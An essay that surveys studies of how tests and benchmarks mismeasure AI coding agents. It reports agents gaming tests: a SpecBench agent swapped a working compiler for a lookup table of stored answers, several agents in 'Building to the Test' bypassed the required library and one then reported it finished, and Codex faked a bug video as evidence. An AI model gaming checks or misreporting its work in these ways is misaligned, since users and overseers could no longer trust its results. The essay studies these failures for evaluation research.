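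Some of the precision also came from training. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects reactions to Carlini's project, including the complaint that the agents had trained on the same code they were asked to reproduce. Lattner agrees that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, into another language. He doesn't fault the agents for this, because he learned from GCC too. Training alone was not enough, though. Carlini reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In Heumann's first month, the agents had their training and the original game to read, but they still got the code wrong until there was a script to check it.

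Another reaction InfoQ collected was that a person had to keep redesigning the tests and getting the agents unstuck. That is fair, but redesigning tests for two weeks is much less work than writing a C compiler, and Carlini says the $20,000 was a fraction of the cost of doing the job by hand. The borrowed test suites and GCC took far more human effort, but people had already done that work for other reasons.

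### Features that work alone but not together

SpecBench removes some of these advantages. Zhao and colleagues set agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). For each task, an agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. It doesn't get a finished program to compare with its own. The researchers have one for each task, which they used to make sure that every test can be passed.

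Each visible test checks a single feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine features the way a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group rows. A held-out test might check that it can join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them, and then filter the groups. The specification already requires such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The measure of interest is the *gap*, the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

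Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out results varied widely. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones, depending on how the search was organised. This gap tended to be larger for larger programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

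Zhao and colleagues also found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks involved difficult interactions between features, and some large ones split neatly into separate parts.

A likely reason for the trend is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. A program with ten features has 45 pairs of features that could go wrong together, and one with a hundred has 4,950. That is 110 times as many pairs, but a suite that tests each feature once grows only tenfold.

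Searching for longer did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising the search: refining a single program, refining a single program while saving the best-scoring version, and exploring several branches. None was best for every agent, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

In one run on the C compiler task, an early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent used GCC to work out the correct output for each visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The new version looked up its input in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search ranked versions by the visible tests, so it picked the table over the real compiler. Carlini's agents also used GCC as an oracle,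 but they used it to find errors in their compiler.

Asking agents to check their own work gave mixed results. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents optimised programs against a simple score, and the researchers then tested whether the programs had really improved. Without self-checking, 78.5% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips raised the score without a real improvement. That share fell to 59.1% when the agents had to check for this problem after every rise in the score. On a second set of tasks, the same instruction raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

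### Are these agents gaming the tests or just making mistakes?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but a gap can also appear when an agent isn't gaming the tests. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together 95% of the time. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs. If the pairs fail independently, the program passes such a test about 60% of the time (0.95^10), a gap of about 40 points.

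Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the difficulty was in building the program. Zhao and colleagues read samples of the code and found that deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare. More often, the models wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of what the other pieces had done. One database program written this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate.

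They also ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together but didn't until a test required it. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many connected requirements at once. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

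A user who sees only the passing tests is misled either way. More tests can help if the agent is capable of the work, but otherwise it needs a better model or more time. SpecBench's agents had only 10 minutes for each step, or 20 on the compiler tasks, and most searches ended within four hours, whereas Carlini's agents had two weeks.

The gap can also make a bad program look good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the scores.

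### A perfect score without the library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a problem that even a complete set of held-out tests of behaviour would have missed. They asked agents to recreate a data table, a web page component that lets people sort columns and select rows, for example. The original was built with the React framework, and the new version had to use Angular instead. The agents could run the original and read its code, so its behaviour served as an exact specification. They also had to deliver the new version as a *library*, a set of parts that other programmers could build into their own websites.

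A set of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's in a web browser. A library does nothing visible until some program uses it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the test code. Six of those 12 used a more cautious prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

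Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four table functions: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In the results table, a run counts as bypassing the library if the page handled at least one of these functions with its own code while the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing.

| | Claude Opus 4.7: scores | Runs bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: scores | Runs bypassing the library |
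|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, cautious prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, and the other scored 161 without using the tests. But seven of the 12 bypassed the library. In one run that scored 221, the agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, delivered no library, and then reported that the component library was finished. Another agent had planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

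To confirm that 12 library parts they had classed as unused really were, Ma and colleagues disabled each one and ran the tests again. The results were the same as before in every case. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demonstration page had its own copy. When they did the same to a Claude library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

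Lack of ability is a weaker explanation here than in SpecBench. Four Claude runs got full marks with a library that the page actually used, so that model could do the whole task. No GPT-5.5 run did this, so the evidence is less clear for that model.

By the usual definition, those seven runs gamed the tests. The request covered both how the table should behave and where the code should be, but the tests measured only the behavior. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all.

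The study covered only 18 runs, two models and one task, so it can show that this happens but not how often. The difference between two of six Claude runs and five of six GPT-5.5 runs could easily be chance. The comparison with the runs that had no tests is also indirect, because those agents didn't build a demonstration page and Ma and colleagues had to write one for each library to score it. A page written to use the library can't leave it unused, although the check could still have found parts missing.

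Those extra pages suggest a remedy, running the tests on a page that the agent didn't write. But each agent had designed its library differently, so Ma and colleagues had to write six pages by hand. To prepare one page in advance, the user would have to write a more precise request, specifying the name of every part of the library and how programs should call it.

### When the agent builds the measurement error

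A specification taken from an existing system is only as good as the record of how that system behaves. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that examines an existing web application, records its behavior, and writes a specification and tests from the record. A separate agent then rebuilds the application without seeing the original code.

One page had an animated counter that ran up to its final number when the page opened. The tool copied the page's text while the counter still showed "0" and took a picture a moment later, when it showed "104+". The agent followed the picture, which happened to capture one moment of the animation, and built a page that always displayed "104+". A person would probably have guessed that the number was meant to move, or at least asked why the text and the picture disagreed.

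In another case, a test typed into a page before the page was ready, so the input disappeared. No real user would type that fast. To make the test pass, the agent bypassed the framework's normal way of handling input, which left odd code in the finished program that had no other purpose.

Fawcett reports only two cases of an agent building a measurement error into its program, and they may share a cause, since both involve pages that hadn't settled. Fawcett also built the tool and did nearly all of the checking. Still, the cases show that any project that generates its tests from an existing program risks recording that program's correct behavior wrongly. This differs from the problem with EvoSuite, whose tests accurately recorded a program's bugs.

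A recording can also be accurate but capture far too little of what an application does. For a to-do list application, the tool's test of the page checked only that three pieces of text appeared, and the agent built a page that showed that text and did nothing else.

Fawcett found another problem with the held-out tests, which the agents were supposed to run once, at the end. When one of these tests failed, its error message printed the expected text, which appeared nowhere else. An agent that ran the tests only once therefore had no way to get the text right beforehand. In one set of nine valid runs, the seven agents that ran the tests at least five times all passed, and the two that ran them once, as instructed, both failed. Fawcett added the missing text to the written specification, and all eight valid runs in the next set passed. However, those agents could still rerun the held-out tests,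 and did so two to five times each.

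## 2026: what tests leave out and what good ones cost

The agent that rebuilt Fawcett's to-do list passed its test with a page that did nothing, but that was an extreme case. In March 2026, METR published a study of more ordinary cases. It examined how many of the patches that pass a project's tests would be accepted by its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into the project.

### What maintainers reject

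METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had previously accepted all 47 human fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose fixes maintainers accepted for 34% of the issues scored 50%. On average, these adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

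Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures were only about code quality. More tests could catch patches that don't work, but they would help much less with working code that is hard to read.

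Maintainers are imperfect oracles too. They rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes but rated the average one about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of those decisions were probably close.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, but somebody would have to write those comments and prompts, which are also specification. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

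METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened.

### Expert-checked tests that were still wrong

OpenAI had found many more such errors a month earlier, among harder tasks. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%.

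The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed. METR's single case doesn't contradict this, because with only 27 issues the true rate could easily be several times higher, and because a maintainer may turn down a patch that works.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, describes four kinds of flaw, and withdraws the recommendation.

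*Overly strict tests* reject working programs over details that weren't in the request. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the request is to show type information in the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, the name used in the official fix. A fix without a function of that name fails before the tests check any diagram.

*Underspecified prompts* leave out something that the tests require. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, a function finds numbers *x* for which *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task description mentions only that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The official change also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but still failed the tests.

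*Low-coverage tests* let incomplete or faulty programs pass. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues describe a famous case outside these benchmarks in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*: the search function for sorted lists in Java's standard library. It repeatedly found the middle of the remaining part of the list by computing (low + high) / 2. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, so on a list of more than about a billion items the sum could wrap round to a negative number. For nearly a decade, no test used a list long enough to reveal the error.

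A *misleading prompt* points the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found such a contradiction in their own benchmark for industrial control software, which runs in repeated cycles called scans. In one task, the hidden reference answers followed a different delay rule from the specification's worked example, so they recorded events one scan later. The error was in the tests, but a failed test doesn't show whether the test or the prompt is wrong.

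A model can sometimes pass a flawed task because its training data included the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it got the option from information about Django's releases that it had learned in training. That information filled the gap in the specification, but it was available only because the answer was already public.

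Models must also be passing some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks, some of them probably because the tests had low coverage.

This checking took more than 7,300 human reviews: three for each of 1,699 tasks, six for each of 138, and five for each of the 286 that OpenAI examined closely in SWE-bench Pro. These reviews only checked tests, most of which the projects' developers had already written. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

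A strict test matters less to someone who wants a working program. If the agent can see the failure, it can rename its function and carry on, whereas the models in these benchmarks couldn't see the tests. Low coverage is worse for that user, because bugs the tests don't cover cause no test failures.

### Faults first blamed on the models

ReviveBench, the benchmark with the delayed scans, has ten tasks in which an agent gets old scientific software running again and 13 in which it builds an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification. Hidden verifiers check the results. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in these verifiers, more than one per task on average. At least 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had first blamed the model.

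Some tests required more accuracy than the specified method could deliver. Running the reference implementation through the verifier hadn't revealed this, partly because the two could share assumptions. The researchers then solved every case with the specified method and measured the error. The method couldn't meet four of the error limits, and they deleted one case.

They found other defects when several models agreed with each other but not with the reference. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, while the reference used a scale factor that the specification had never defined. They found the delayed scans the same way. Earlier checks had missed that error because the reference implementation had generated the reference answers, so the two were bound to agree. Liu and colleagues recommend including some answers worked out by hand.

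AlphaCode and CodeT treated agreement among programs as evidence that they were right. Here, agreement was a reason to doubt the test, though it didn't always show what was wrong. In one case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was correct. The software that produced the reference had repaired a shape with crossing edges before measuring it, and the grading software had not. Models can also make the same mistake, so someone still has to investigate.

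The two false positives were of different kinds. One rule gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases, so with 13 circuit designs, 12 passes were enough, even if a solver had proved the thirteenth wrong.

The other was in a task to simulate the flow of a fluid, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow in each part. One 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated exact solutions printed in the specification and reported an error measure as zero without calculating it. When the researchers changed only the name of one output, the program passed every check, because the verifier used the reported value instead of recalculating it.

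Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that these checks showed the models had written real simulations. The three strongest models did write real simulations, in 477 to 1,560 lines, but the tests didn't require them to.

Running the agents was cheap by comparison. For seven of the eight models, 215 runs cost $610.70 in total, which would pay for very little of an engineer's time.

### Rules and reference programs instead of separate answers

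An ordinary test pairs an input with its right answer. For a *property-based test*, a programmer writes only a rule that every right answer obeys, and a computer generates the inputs. For the middle value of a list, the rule could be that at least half the numbers are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller.

On [2, 9, 1], this rule rejects the mean, 4, because only one of the three numbers is that large, and the last element, 1, because only one is that small. It also rejects the program that returns the second-smallest number, once a random list contains five different numbers. But on [1, 2, 3, 10] the rule accepts 2, 2.5, 2.7 and 3, so the user still has to decide what the program should return for lists of even length.

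*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes Centaur, a processor designer that tested almost entirely with random inputs. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Centaur had almost no handwritten tests and didn't normally review code, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that testing took about 55% of the effort, since half the engineers were testers and, for about a tenth of the time, everyone stopped adding features to look for bugs.

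Luu doesn't think this level of effort explains most of the difference from ordinary software companies, and reports that the method has worked on every kind of software tried since. But processors are a favourable case, because Centaur's chips had to run programs written for Intel's, so much of the correct behaviour was already settled.

Models reduce the work of testing but still need direction. According to Luu, a model told to write a random-testing program will find real bugs in most projects within minutes. But the program will miss basic things that a person would cover even in a hurry, unless someone explains which inputs to vary and how to combine them.

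A model can also suggest the rules. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out rules code should obey and then tests whether it obeys them. The agent found bugs in the widely used Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, but people had to check the results extensively. A rule can look reasonable even if the code was never meant to obey it, like the sign-flipping rule when the user wants the lower median.

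If a trusted program already exists, the rule can be to match its behavior. Liu and colleagues spent about $39 having a model build a 7,520-line set of tools for programming industrial controllers. They generated random controller programs, ran them with both the new tools and a reference interpreter, and got matching results for 298 of 300. The $39 doesn't include the interpreter, and the delayed scans show that a reference needs checking too.

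### Models that check the tests

OpenAI used models to reduce the human work in its second audit. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Engineers didn't have to review the other 445, which saved about 2,200 reviews at five per task. The filter may have missed some broken tasks, so their true share could be higher than the audit found.

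Agents ran tests and explored the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers, working in parallel, found 249. The engineers' most common verdict was never "not broken" for a flagged task, so the filter seems to have flagged few tasks wrongly.

The engineers and the agents' process differed most on low coverage, meaning what the tests failed to check. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' process for only 4.1%. The Qwen team's model had a similar weakness, as it was better at judging whether a request was clear than whether the tests matched it.

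Models can also produce false evidence. Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had caused a bug, and then to prove that it had the right one. Codex made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried this by hand and found that Codex had recorded an artificial browser set-up designed to fake the bug. Luu has since found that having several independent agents check each reported bug greatly reduces false alarms, though this takes extra computation.

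### Proofs in place of tests

A random tester leaves most inputs untested no matter how many it tries, but a proof can cover all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from the existing *fuzz tests* that Google's OSS-Fuzz runs. These tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned them into formal properties and proved these for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each property is that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check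 written into the code).

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that a typical one has 600,000. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step. The work took a few weeks and uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

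The proofs apply to a model of one type of processor running single-threaded programs under Linux. They also do little to establish that the output is right. A library that returned the mean instead of the median would satisfy the property as long as it didn't crash and the fuzz test didn't check the answer. "Don't crash" is a useful property partly because nearly every user wants it, so one statement can serve for 123 libraries, but what each library should do has to be specified separately.

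Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* about the start-ups now working on verification: someone must first write down formally how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the limits of the 123 proofs support it.

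Amrollahi and colleagues wrote formal specifications for parts of SWE-bench projects where six bugs had got past the tests. Each specification distinguished the faulty code from the later fix. But they wrote the specifications by hand after the bugs were known. Someone writing a specification in advance wouldn't know which details would matter.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much telling a model the rules software should follow helps it find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. When it tried to prove the code correct informally, it found eight bugs without being told the rule and all 21 when told. When it reviewed the code instead, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

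Part of that gain comes from a hint about where to look, since the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke. Models are also getting better at working out the rules. When they reviewed the code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recognised many of the older bugs from training, but on the nine that no model recognised, the same three found none, one and five.

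Informal proofs also revealed more than 100 bugs in a widely used verifier, the part of Linux that decides whether certain small programs are safe to run inside the system's core.

As with STOKE, an existing program can supply the property to prove. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy, so nobody has to write a specification for each piece of code.

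### Twice as many changes, the same share undone

One large study found no sign that heavy use of AI leads companies to revert, or undo, a larger share of their changes, even though so many patches that pass tests are unfit to use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), by a different He and colleagues from the group behind *Verification Trap*, followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of changes each developer proposed doubled, but the share that the company later reverted didn't rise.

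This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of METR's results. The models METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, while developers at a company can correct or discard a patch before anyone else relies on it.

But a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Reverts are therefore much better at showing failures that appear quickly, such as a crash or a broken feature, than code that works but is hard to maintain, or a security hole that nobody has found. Developers also often fix a faulty change with another change, which doesn't count as a revert. If people had less time to examine each change, they may have noticed fewer problems, and the revert rate could have stayed level while quality fell. Even if quality held up, the same revert rate on twice as many changes means twice as many reverts.
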